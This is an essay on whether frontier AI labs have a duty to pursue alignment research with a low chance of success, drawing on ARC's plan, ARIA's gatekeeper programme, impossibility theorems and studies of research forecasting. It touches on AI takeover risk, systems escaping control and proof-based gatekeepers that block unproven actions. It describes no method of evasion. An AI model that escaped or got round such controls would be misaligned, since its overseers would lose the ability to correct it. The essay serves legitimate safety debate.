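# The obligation to pursue alignment research approaches with a low chance of success

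## What it means to owe an attempt at alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody has shown how to align a system far more capable than the people who oversee it, and researchers disagree about which approach is most likely to work. Staff, computing power and time are limited, so every lab leaves most ideas untried. That is often reasonable. It is harder to judge whether a lab can do wrong by not trying an idea that will probably fail but would make a catastrophe less likely if it worked.

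Hardly anyone has written directly about whether people are obliged to pursue alignment research with a low chance of success. Philosophers have studied duties to attempt things that may fail, decision theorists have studied small chances of very large benefits, and alignment researchers argue about which projects deserve people and money. Answering the question requires drawing on all of this work, but first distinguishing the several things that "ought to try" and "chance of success" can mean.

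### Approaches and long shots

An approach is a line of alignment research with its own idea of how to make a system safe. Arb Research lists dozens of them in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field. In debate, for example, developers have AI systems argue with each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers in agent foundations try to give concepts such as agency and abstraction a mathematical basis. The most common approach is iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model step by step by optimising its outputs. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time staff, far more than most other approaches. It spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figure is accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude.

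A low-probability approach, or long shot, is one that informed people expect to fail but do not consider impossible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on a clear example. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to lead it. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argues that many of these methods would fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, because the methods work by adjusting those details.

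ARC plans first to look for mechanistic explanations of a neural network's behaviour in training, which derive the behaviour from the network's internal computation rather than from observing its outputs. Researchers would then use these explanations to predict how the model will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to define a better loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that an automated search could do both, which he thinks is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. This is a founder's estimate in a post that also recruits staff, and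 a sceptic may well put it lower. Christiano is also close to the labs' side of the decision, since the OpenAI Foundation has announced that he is joining its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

Formal proof is another ambitious approach. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, published its plan for the Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original plan, in which researchers would show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that block any action that has not been proved safe.

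AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment team, makes a more general case for long shots. It argues that nobody yet knows which ideas will solve alignment, that most of the possible directions are unexplored, and that talent and money go to a handful of agendas. It therefore recommends taking "many shots on goal". Any single neglected approach will probably fail, but a field that tries many has a much better chance of finding one that works. The company provides researchers with engineers, management and computing power so that they can quickly find out which ideas work. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the survey's entry on this work, estimates 15 full-time staff.

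If ten approaches each have a 2% chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 18%. With fifty approaches, it is about 64%. The argument is weakest in relying on independence, because if the ten share an assumption that is false, they all fail, and trying ten is hardly better than trying one. Christiano's worry about existing methods is of this kind. It strengthens the case for neglected approaches only if they would fail for different reasons from the popular ones.

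AE Studio also claims that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence, but it gives no source for the figure. On an older site, it went further and wrote that no one had really tried yet. The argument does not depend on either claim. But to establish an obligation for anyone in particular, it must show why a given lab should pursue a given approach. Even if the field should try fifty long shots, Anthropic, for example, may have no obligation to try any particular one of them.

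### What a lab may do, has reason to do, and must do

Someone who tells a lab that it "should" take up ARC's plan could mean one of three things.

The weakest claim is that the lab would do no wrong by putting people on the plan. Even this can be false, for instance where the research itself creates a danger.

A stronger claim is that the lab has a reason to do so. Other reasons can outweigh it, and a lab that acts on the better reason has nothing to apologise for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, is an example. MIRI (2024) came to believe that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research, and it turned its main effort to informing policymakers and the public. It could make that choice without thinking alignment research worthless, and it still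 supports some of it.

The strongest claim is that the lab has a duty to pursue the approach and does wrong if it leaves it alone. Gardner (2004), in *The Wrongdoing that Gets Results*, defines a duty as a reason that is both categorical and mandatory. A categorical reason applies to people whatever their own goals are. A reason is mandatory, in an analysis Gardner takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, if there are further reasons not to act on some of the considerations against it. Gardner's example is shopping for a dinner party. A person who has already invited guests has a reason to shop even if he no longer feels like entertaining. If that reason is also a duty, he may not stay at home merely because shopping is inconvenient or expensive.

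Those who call for long shots mostly argue for the second claim. Christiano describes the next few years at ARC as an exceptional opportunity and urges people to consider working there. AE Studio invites collaborators and funders. Neither argues that a lab that declines has wronged anybody. To establish a duty, one would have to show that the reason has both of Gardner's features. The first looks fairly easy to show, because a company's reason not to cause a disaster with its own product surely does not depend on whether the company cares. The second is harder. Perhaps inconvenience or a somewhat lower profit does not excuse a lab from trying. But a lab must be able to decline on the grounds that the same researchers would prevent more harm on another project, and labs will very often give that reason for declining a long shot.

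### Trying and succeeding

A duty to succeed requires bringing a result about, while a duty to try requires only acting in a way that gives the result some chance. A lab with a duty to succeed at alignment would breach it as soon as its system escaped control, however hard the lab had worked on the problem. If its duty were only to try, the lab would breach it only if its efforts had fallen short.

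Gardner shows that a reason to succeed differs from a reason to try. Suppose a man's mother expects him to call on her birthday. If he calls her by pressing the wrong button, he has done what her expectation gave him reason to do, though he never tried. If the line is busy, he has reason to try again. If she is camping in the mountains and cannot be reached, he no longer has that reason to try. In this kind of case, the reason to try derives from the reason to succeed and lasts only as long as trying can contribute to success. The same holds for much alignment work. If another lab published a reliable method tomorrow, most of the reason to keep trying approaches that are unlikely to work would disappear, even for a lab that had contributed nothing.

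Gardner also sets out Kant's argument that nobody can have a duty to succeed, except where trying already amounts to success. The premises are that doing one's duty has unconditional value, that only a good will gives our actions such value, and that a good will affects only the part of an action that consists in trying. On this view, a lab could have a duty to try to align its systems but never a duty to align them. Many people will find that too lenient towards a company whose product does enormous damage. The dispute matters little for long shots, though, because Kant accepts duties to try, and a duty to succeed, if labs have one, is an obvious possible source of a reason to try.

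A duty to try an approach requires enough effort to give it a real chance. In Gardner's account, English negligence law requires reasonable care, so a sloppy person may do his best and still fall short. By analogy, a lab would not fulfill a duty to try by giving one junior researcher a spare month.

Gardner holds that a reason to succeed gives rise to a reason to try if and only if trying will eventually bring success. A lab therefore has this kind of reason to try an approach that seems unlikely to succeed only if the approach would in fact work. Nobody can know that beforehand, so the lab can only go by its evidence. Gardner adds that a person must detect some possibility of success to treat a reason to succeed as a reason to try, but this does not settle how likely success must be before there is a duty to try.

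### Four meanings of "chance of success"

When researchers estimate an approach's chance of success, they may mean the chance that the idea is sound, that researchers finish the work in time, that developers adopt it, or that it changes the outcome. Each of these depends on the ones before it, at least in the simplest case.

Soundness is the question of whether the idea could work at all, given enough time and skill. A person can easily be optimistic about soundness and pessimistic about everything else. According to *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there is no reason in principle why humanity could not build an aligned superintelligence, given enough understanding and different formal tools, but the whole current approach to AI is a dead end for alignment.

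Timing is a separate matter. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Timing also changed part of ARIA's programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop the specialised AI capabilities that the plan required, but it cancelled the selection because general models now seemed likely to acquire many of those capabilities anyway. ARIA wrote that its conviction in the vision was unchanged.

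Working on a slow idea can make sense even when the deadline is short. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, any delay people can arrange will probably last months or years rather than decades, and immediate threats will take up most of their attention. They might then be able to use an approach that somebody had already worked out, but they would not have time to develop one from scratch.

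Adoption depends on people other than the researchers. Ammann reports that by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient instead. The mathematics of gatekeepers was still as sound as before. AE Studio tries to address adoption by looking for methods that make a model more capable as well as better aligned, in the hope that they will survive further improvements to the model. Developers would have a commercial motive to use such methods, whereas they have a motive to leave out ones that make a model slower or less useful.

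The last factor is the effect on the outcome. A method can work, arrive in time and come into general use, and still make little difference, because the disaster would not have happened even without it or because it happens by another route. Christiano, for example, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, but estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", such as from 20% to 19.6%. If success removed the whole risk and could not happen without ARC, a 10% chance would bring 20% down to 18%, a reduction of 2 percentage points. His estimate is a fifth of that, 0.4 points, even though it includes some smaller ways the work might help.

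Two people can agree on every fact about an approach and still give very different chances of success. Suppose the approach has four steps, each with an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. One person may quote the 50% chance for a single step, and the other the chance that all four succeed, which is about 6%. Anyone who makes a duty depend on the chance of success has to specify which chance they mean.

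### Three standards and a worked case

There are three main candidates for a rule that connects the chance of success to a duty.

- **Impossibility standard:** a lab must pursue an approach unless someone has shown that it cannot work.
- **Reasonable-likelihood standard:** a lab has a duty to pursue an approach only if the attempt would have a fair chance of success.
- **Expected-value standard:** a lab should multiply the probability of each result by what is at stake, subtract the costs, and compare the options.

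ARC's plan would meet the first standard, since nobody has shown that it cannot work. Whether it meets the second is debatable, because people can disagree about whether 10% is a fair chance. Applying the third requires knowing what else the same people could do.

An invented example with numbers makes the standards easier to compare. A lab has 20 researcher-years available, where a researcher-year is one person's work for one year. It can use them on approach L, which is unlikely to work, or on further research into approach M, which is already its main line of work.

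| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Effort available, for L or for more of M | 20 researcher-years |
| Risk of catastrophe as things stand | 10% |
| Chance that L yields a working method in time | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 8% |
| Reduction in risk from the same effort on M | 0.03 percentage points |
| Chance that L fails but people trust it | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if that happens | 12% |
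| Cost of a first test of L | 2 researcher-years |
| Chance that the test passes L if L works | 90% |
| Chance that the test passes L if L does not work | 10% |

The 2% covers only soundness and timing. The fall from 10% to 8% already includes adoption and the effect on the outcome, because it is what a working method would achieve given how widely developers would use it. The figure for M is small because it counts only what 20 more researcher-years would add to the work already under way, not the full value of M.

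The 1% stands for false assurance, where people trust a method that does not work and therefore take risks they would otherwise have avoided. In all the remaining cases, L fails, people recognise the failure, and the risk stays at 10%.

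## Checking whether the approach has been proved impossible

Under the impossibility standard, only a proof that an approach cannot work releases a lab from the duty to pursue it. Much of the standard's appeal comes from an old principle in ethics, "ought implies can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If an approach is proved impossible, then no lab has a duty to make it work. The principle does not settle whether a lab has a duty when there is no such proof.

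### What "ought implies can" requires

In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version of "ought implies can" on which a person who has an obligation at a given time must, at that time, have both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. It does not have to make success likely. A chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually beats her, but she must know how to play. Vranas argues that an obligation to do something involves a reason to do it, that a reason for action is a reason for something the person could do, and that a person could do only what she has the ability and opportunity to do.

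On this version, poor odds do not cancel a duty, but not knowing how to fulfil it may. Labs do not yet know how to align superhuman systems, so they arguably cannot have a duty to do so today. They do know how to run experiments and look for proofs, so they could still have a duty to do research.

Obligations can also expire. In one of Vranas's examples, robbers take a debtor's money ten minutes before his loan is due. He is no longer obligated to pay on time, but he becomes obligated to pay as soon as he can. Similarly, if someone proved a project hopeless when a lab was halfway through it, the lab's duty to finish would end, and it might acquire a new duty, such as warning people who were relying on the result.

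Critics of the principle that "ought" implies "can" think it excuses too much. A student who went to the movies instead of writing a paper cannot hand it in when three minutes remain before the deadline, but he is still to blame. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, answers that the meaning of "ought" depends on the purpose of the conversation. It implies "can" when people are deciding what to do, but not when they are describing an ideal. When they are assigning blame, inability excuses only someone who is not to blame for it. A lab choosing its next project may therefore leave out whatever is impossible. But if the lab rushed its product and used up the time an approach needed, the lack of time does not excuse it.

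### What a proof has to cover

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty claimed limits that bear on AI, from Gödel's theorems in logic to results on fairness. They define an impossibility theorem as one showing that a problem cannot be solved as described in the claim. A small change in the description can make the problem solvable. They find that some theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. For example, they class the uncontrollability of AI as proved only loosely and under degenerate conditions. They conclude that results from logic and computability rule out only 100% guarantees.

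A theorem would free a lab from pursuing approach L, the unlikely option in the worked case, only if it addressed the problem L is meant to solve and its assumptions held for the lab's systems. It would also have to rule out the benefit the lab hopes for, which is a lower risk of catastrophe. A proof that no method can bring the risk to zero would not rule out lowering it.

New claims of impossibility keep appearing. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for instance, sets out five "pillars of impossibility", according to which aligned systems cannot be found, checked, learned or stored, and training makes matters worse. The older and simpler results show more clearly what such theorems establish.

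### A limit from computability

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, treat an AI model as a computer program. They assume that people have already written down what they want as a second program, the judge, which determines whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. They also assume that some outputs are unacceptable and that every input has at least one acceptable output. They then ask whether anyone could write a verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI model and always determines correctly whether all the model's outputs will be acceptable.

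Suppose someone has written a verifier that correctly decides whether any program is aligned, meaning that all its outputs pass a given test. An adversary could then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and can reproduce its own code. This program runs the verifier on itself. If the verifier answers "aligned", the program produces an output that fails the test, and if it answers "misaligned", the program produces only outputs that pass. The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every program.

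This is a case of Rice's theorem, from 1953. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Real computers have finite memory, so a much larger computer could in principle check a smaller one. But Melo and colleagues point out that checking the larger one would then require a still larger computer.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose what kind of program to build. Melo and colleagues show that developers could start with a few components and operations they have proved safe and combine them into an unlimited number of provably safe systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, and that these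 properties are decidable.

An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, so a developer could in theory run it on every possible input and check each output. But even inputs of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, would give about 2 × 10^90 cases. It would take less computation to run the judge on each output as the model produces it, and to substitute a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. The gatekeepers in ARIA's original plan are similar. Writing the judge is the hard part, and Melo and colleagues assume that one is available.

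Agents pose a further difficulty. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a preprint of the same paper, explains that a model that always halts may run forever when a developer uses it as an agent, feeding its outputs back in through a loop, so the guarantee for a single output no longer covers the whole system. The preprint suggests a built-in limit on the number of steps, and stresses that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

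The theorem rules out a universal test for finished models, but people may still be able to design systems that can be checked. Nobody has shown that such a system could match today's best models, which developers train rather than assemble from proven parts.

In a more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use similar mathematics to argue for a bolder claim, that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. They claim to rule out perfect alignment and full control, but they still propose reducing the danger by letting many AI agents with different goals keep each other in check. To test this, they staged ten ethical debates between language models and found that the opinions of open models changed more than those of proprietary ones. This is weak evidence for safety, because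 a change of opinion in a debate doesn't prevent any harm. But the proposal shows that even people who believe they have proved misalignment inevitable can see a point in safety research.

### A limit from computing resources

A problem can be solvable in principle and still need more time or computing power than anyone will ever have. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication humans and AI systems need to reach agreement. In the model, N agents work on M tasks, each with at most D possible states. For every task, the agents exchange messages until their estimates of how good the outcome is differ by at most ε. The probability that they fail to get this close is at most δ. Nayebi assumes that the agents are rational and have unlimited computing power, but not that they start with the same beliefs.

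He proves that the agents will agree after a number of messages of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one human, one AI system and one task, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task. The problem is that D can be enormous. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. At one message per state and a billion messages a second, the exchange would take about 40 trillion years.

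This formula is an upper bound, so the agents may need fewer messages than it gives. Nayebi also derives a lower bound and concludes from it that nothing can make alignment fast once the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. When he gives the agents limited computing power and noisy messages, alignment takes exponentially longer.

If a theorem like this covered approach L, it could free a lab from the obligation to pursue it just as well as a proof of logical impossibility, since no lab has trillions of years. But the time required depends heavily on the assumptions. Nayebi cites an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi also identifies conditions that make alignment more feasible, such as avoiding the explosion in the number of states. He treats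 his results as a guide to what to avoid in practice. An approach that requires agreement on every task in an enormous space looks hopeless, but one that aims to prevent a few kinds of disaster may need much less agreement.

### A limit from combining values

Even with unlimited computing power, developers would still have to decide what an AI system should aim for. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to this problem. The simplest theorem uses four conditions on what makes one population better than another, and many people find each condition hard to deny.

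The first condition is that some population of very happy people, all equally happy, is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose that a million people with a welfare of 100 are such a population. Now raise them all to 101 and add a huge group of people with a welfare of 1. This does not make things worse under the second condition, which is that making the existing people better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse. Next, replace this unequal population with one of the same size where everyone has a welfare of 2. If the added group was large enough, this is at least as good under the third condition, which expresses an aversion to inequality. Finally, give everyone 3 instead of 2. This is better under the fourth condition, which is that an equal population in which everyone is better off is better. A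 huge population with a welfare of 3 is therefore better than the million people with 100, which contradicts the first condition.

Therefore, no total ordering, a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes, can satisfy all four conditions. Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not avoid the problem, because a system that learns a total ordering must still violate one of the conditions. He also does not think developers should simply pick a condition to give up, because there is little agreement about which one.

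Eckersley's solution is to drop the total ordering. A system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, or it could be, say, 70% confident that one is better. If the system uses incomparable pairs to escape a cycle like the one above, at least two steps in the cycle must become uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the other steps would still determine how that pair ranks. The drawback is that the system sometimes has no clear instruction. It might then do nothing, ask a human or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

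The theorem is a serious obstacle to any plan for giving an AI system a complete formula for the good of humanity, but most alignment work has a narrower aim. ARC's plan, for example, does not require a ranking of all possible populations. A proof would threaten that plan only if it disproved the plan's own assumptions, for instance by showing that explanations of a network's behaviour are always far too hard to find.

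### Two burdens of proof

Under the impossibility standard, those who want to stop pursuing an approach must prove that it is hopeless. Others argue that advanced AI should not be built unless its developers prove that it can be made safe. Melo and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, regard provably safe systems as the only viable path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

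The two rules can look like opposite answers to the same question, but one is about research and the other is about building.

| What people have proved | Rule for research | Rule for building |
|---|---|---|
| The approach cannot work | No duty to try it | Do not build in reliance on it |
| Nothing either way | Try it | Do not build |
| The approach makes the system safe | Use it | Building is permissible |

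A lab could follow both rules at once. In the middle row, which describes the present, it would work on alignment and not build the system. The rules conflict only when the research requires building the dangerous system. It makes sense to demand more proof before building than before starting research, because failed research usually loses the lab some researcher-years, while an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.

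The rule for building also requires a proof that covers the system the lab intends to build, not just a proof that alignment is possible in principle. Melo and colleagues note that a program that halts immediately is safe, but that doesn't show whether a particular powerful system is safe.

Looking for proofs of impossibility can be useful safety research. In the comments on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post that its author no longer endorses, one reader reports that Yampolskiy has called such a proof highly valuable. The reader adds that being nearly certain that alignment is impossible would justify putting more resources into bans and regulation. The reasoning is sound, because a lab that knew an approach was hopeless could move its researchers to other work, and governments would have a stronger case for stopping development.

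### Why a missing disproof does not create a duty

"Ought implies can" means that someone who cannot do something has no duty to do it. It doesn't follow that being able to do something creates a duty to do it. For example, a lab could repaint its offices every week, but nobody thinks it has to. If approach L has not been proved impossible, the lab has one less excuse for ignoring it. The lab still needs a separate reason to pursue L, such as the harm that L might prevent.

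The standard is also too demanding. If there are fifty unrefuted approaches and each needs 20 researcher-years, the lab would need 1,000 researcher-years to pursue them all, and it has only 20. A defender might reply that each duty is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and that the lab could fulfil any one of them. But then the lab would have fifty duties of the same kind and no way to choose between them under the standard. It would have to compare the approaches' chances of success, their benefits and the resources they need, none of which are part of the standard.

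Worse, the standard favours vague ideas. ARC has stated its assumptions clearly enough that a mathematician could try to refute them. A proposal to make AI safe by "giving it wisdom" is too vague to refute, so the standard would require a lab to pursue it indefinitely.

The standard is partly right, because a lab should not treat its own pessimism as proof that an approach is impossible. Another commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* points out that problems nobody yet knows how to solve always look impossible, and recalls that Lord Kelvin thought science could never explain the influence of life on matter. An approach that looks hopeless may still have a low but non-zero chance of success. Whether that chance is enough to create a duty to pursue it is a separate question.

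### What a lab still owes when an approach is hopeless

Some people feel bound to pursue a goal even when they know they will fail. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens ask whether these people can be right. In their main example, a repressive state will stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours. Her rescue is "manifestly unattainable", meaning people know they are certain to fail even if they try and do not give up. Southwood and Wiens accept that nobody can have a duty to save her, but they consider five candidates for a duty to pursue her rescue.

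The obvious one is a duty to try. On their account, trying means acting with the intention of giving oneself at least some chance of success, and nobody can rationally intend this while knowing that there is no chance. They also doubt that there is a duty to try when success is impossible but nobody knows it. A lab that has seen a valid proof that approach L cannot work therefore has no duty to try L. Its researchers could keep writing code, but they could not rationally intend to make L work.

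A duty to approximate requires bringing about something sufficiently similar to the original goal. In the woman's case, nothing similar is achievable. People who settle for an approximation may also have given up on the goal itself, which this kind of duty is supposed to forbid. This second objection hardly matters for research. If no universal verifier is possible, a lab that designs one checkable system has given up the original goal but may still have done what was most useful.

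People might instead have a duty to do their part in a joint effort. Southwood and Wiens reply that such a duty usually depends on whether others will do theirs. They describe a surgeon who is supposed to cut out part of an organ and a colleague who is supposed to stitch the wound. If the colleague has gone golfing, cutting only makes the patient's death more painful. The duty not to give up on the woman seems to hold whatever others do, but a lab's duty to do its part in a shared safety scheme may well depend on whether other labs join.

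The philosopher Pablo Gilabert describes "dynamic duties", which are duties to change the circumstances so that a goal becomes achievable, and then to achieve it. Someone too poor to give $1,000 a month to charity might have a duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. There can be no such duty to save the woman, because no change that people could make in time would save her. Nor can there be a duty to make an approach work if a theorem rules it out, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. But if an approach is hopeless only because there is too little time or computing power, a lab may be able to change that, for example by postponing a release.

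Southwood and Wiens accept only the last candidate, a duty to devote oneself to the goal. People devote themselves to an outcome when they value it and therefore do things that would help to achieve it in favourable conditions. They may protest against the stoning and lobby governments, knowing that it will not work. Their devotion is justified by a reason to honour a value, in this case the woman's status as a person. A reason to promote a value, or bring about more of it, cannot justify devotion to a hopeless goal. If ending factory farming is unattainable, a person who wants less animal suffering can reduce it in other ways.

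Alignment research falls on the promoting side because its purpose is to make a catastrophe less likely, so a project that cannot do this is pointless. In the worked case, if someone proved that L cannot work, 20 researcher-years on L would not reduce the risk, while the same effort on M would still reduce it by 0.03 percentage points. Assigning scarce researchers to a project that everyone knows to be futile seems a poor way to show respect to people whom those researchers could protect, even if a lab that endangers people owes them a sign of respect as well as a lower risk.

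Southwood and Wiens hold that more important considerations can outweigh a duty of devotion. They think this leaves a "moral remainder", such as regret and a need to explain oneself to those who go on suffering. They also consider someone who carelessly misses the last flight to a friend's wedding. He should find a way to make amends rather than devote himself to attending a wedding he can no longer reach. A lab whose own haste has made an approach impossible is in much the same position, and owes the people it has endangered an honest account and whatever protection is still possible.

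## Estimating the chance of success

In the worked case, approach L's 2% chance of yielding a working method in time is an assumption. A real lab would have to estimate this chance, and could do so by multiplying the separate steps' chances of success, comparing L with earlier research programmes, asking experts or running a small trial.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose approach L works in time only if its main assumption is true, researchers can apply the idea to large models, and they finish before the deadline. If a lab puts the chances of these three conditions at 20%, 40% and 25%, the product is 2%.

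The arithmetic is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. *The multiple stage fallacy* gives an example of what happens when people forget this. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed the first four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Whatever had helped him pass four stages would probably also help him pass the last two.

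The steps of a research project can be correlated in the same way. If L's assumption proved true and the method worked on large models, the lab would probably give the project more staff, so the chance of finishing in time might be 50% instead of 25%. There can also be more than one way to complete a step. If the planned way of applying L to large models fails, a second way might have a 40% chance of working, which would raise that step's chance of success from 40% to 64%.

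| Step | First estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The main assumption is true | 20% | 20% |
| The method works on large models | 40% | 64% |
| Researchers finish in time | 25% | 50% |
| All three | 2% | 6.4% |

The corrections more than triple the estimate, although nobody has learned anything new about L.

The method can also give too high a figure, for example if the lab overlooks a step. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how adding up the chances of many alternative routes to the same result can also lead to an overestimate. An advocate of L might list five ways it could succeed, give each a 4% chance, and arrive at 20%. But if all five depend on the same assumption, which has only a 6% chance of being true, the total cannot exceed 6%.

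### Comparisons, experts and trials

A lab could instead ask how often similar projects have succeeded. One simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of the next success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. A project that is still running does not count as a failure. If the lab counted 48 past projects as similar and all had failed, the rule would give 1/50, or 2%. If it counted only 18 of them, the rule would give 1/20, or 5%. The estimate therefore depends largely on which projects the lab counts as similar.

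*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 forum post, compares alignment with programmes such as the steam engine and Apollo by the person-years of work they took, and guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. But the steam engine and Apollo both succeeded, so their person-years show how much work success took, not how often such efforts fail. Comparing alignment with an unsolved problem in mathematics would give a far less hopeful estimate.

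Asking experts is quicker, but the people who know an approach best have often chosen to work on it, and its critics may know it only in outline. Averaging many answers removes some of the random error, but not an error that all the experts share, such as a mistaken belief that current models will keep working the way they do now.

A small trial gives the lab evidence about the approach, but the usual mistake is to read too much into success on an easy version of the problem. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. A method that controls today's models may fail on a system that understands the method better than its inventors do. An approach may also fail in a trial now but work later, if it needs more capable models.

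### How well experts predict research results

Much of the evidence on expert prediction comes from funders, who ask scientists to score proposals and can later see what the research produced. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percentiles at the US National Institutes of Health, a large public funder of medical research. It compared the scores with how often other scientists cited the resulting papers.

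The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half has a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

The analysis covers only proposals that reviewers already considered very good, so it does not test whether reviewers can identify weak ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. All studies of this kind are also limited because nobody can observe what a rejected project would have achieved.

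Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, gets around this by using papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews even of papers it rejects. Authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere, so Wang could track later citations for many of the 10,625 rejections in the sample. He then asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had more places. Choosing the papers with the highest average review scores gave better results than a lottery, so the scores contained useful information even about rejected papers.

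Wang was mainly interested in "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given them to its reviewers since 2017. To simulate this, Wang picked papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. When the extra places amounted to 10% of the year's acceptances, these papers did about as well as papers chosen by lottery. The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the golden-ticket papers, with a 95% interval from 4.35 to 11.09.

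Long shots often depend on a single passionate advocate, and Wang's result suggests that labs should not give that person's confidence much extra weight. But Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers, and the study used finished papers, which are easier to judge than plans. Citation percentiles also understate very large successes, because a paper that changes a field ranks only slightly above one that is merely popular. A rule that found one field-changing paper among many failures would therefore look worse in this study than it was.

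Other studies that Wang reviews suggest that reviewers' scores are too noisy for fine distinctions. Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated different draws of reviewers for an Australian funder and found that 59% of its 620 successful applications would have missed out in some draws. Danthi and colleagues (2015) studied 165 heart, lung and blood research grants that missed the usual cut-off but were funded through a temporary increase in American funding. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants above the cut-off. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) examined 105 studies and concluded that peer review predicts later performance weakly at best, and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work. A lab that asks established researchers about an unusual approach may therefore get too low an estimate of its chance of success.

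These studies mostly test whether experts can rank projects. An expert could correctly rank L below M and still be wrong about whether L's chance is 2% or 10%.

### Forecasts of AI and successes nobody observes

Some forecasts of AI progress have proved too fast and others too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described very rapid automation of AI research. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo later wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that 2027 had only ever been a central estimate. At ARIA, Dalrymple found that frontier models improved faster than he had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected.

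These are only a few cases, and the forecasters themselves reported the outcomes. A proper test would count every forecast, including forgotten failures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the early economic forecaster Roger Babson, whose methods did not work especially well but who heavily advertised his more successful predictions.

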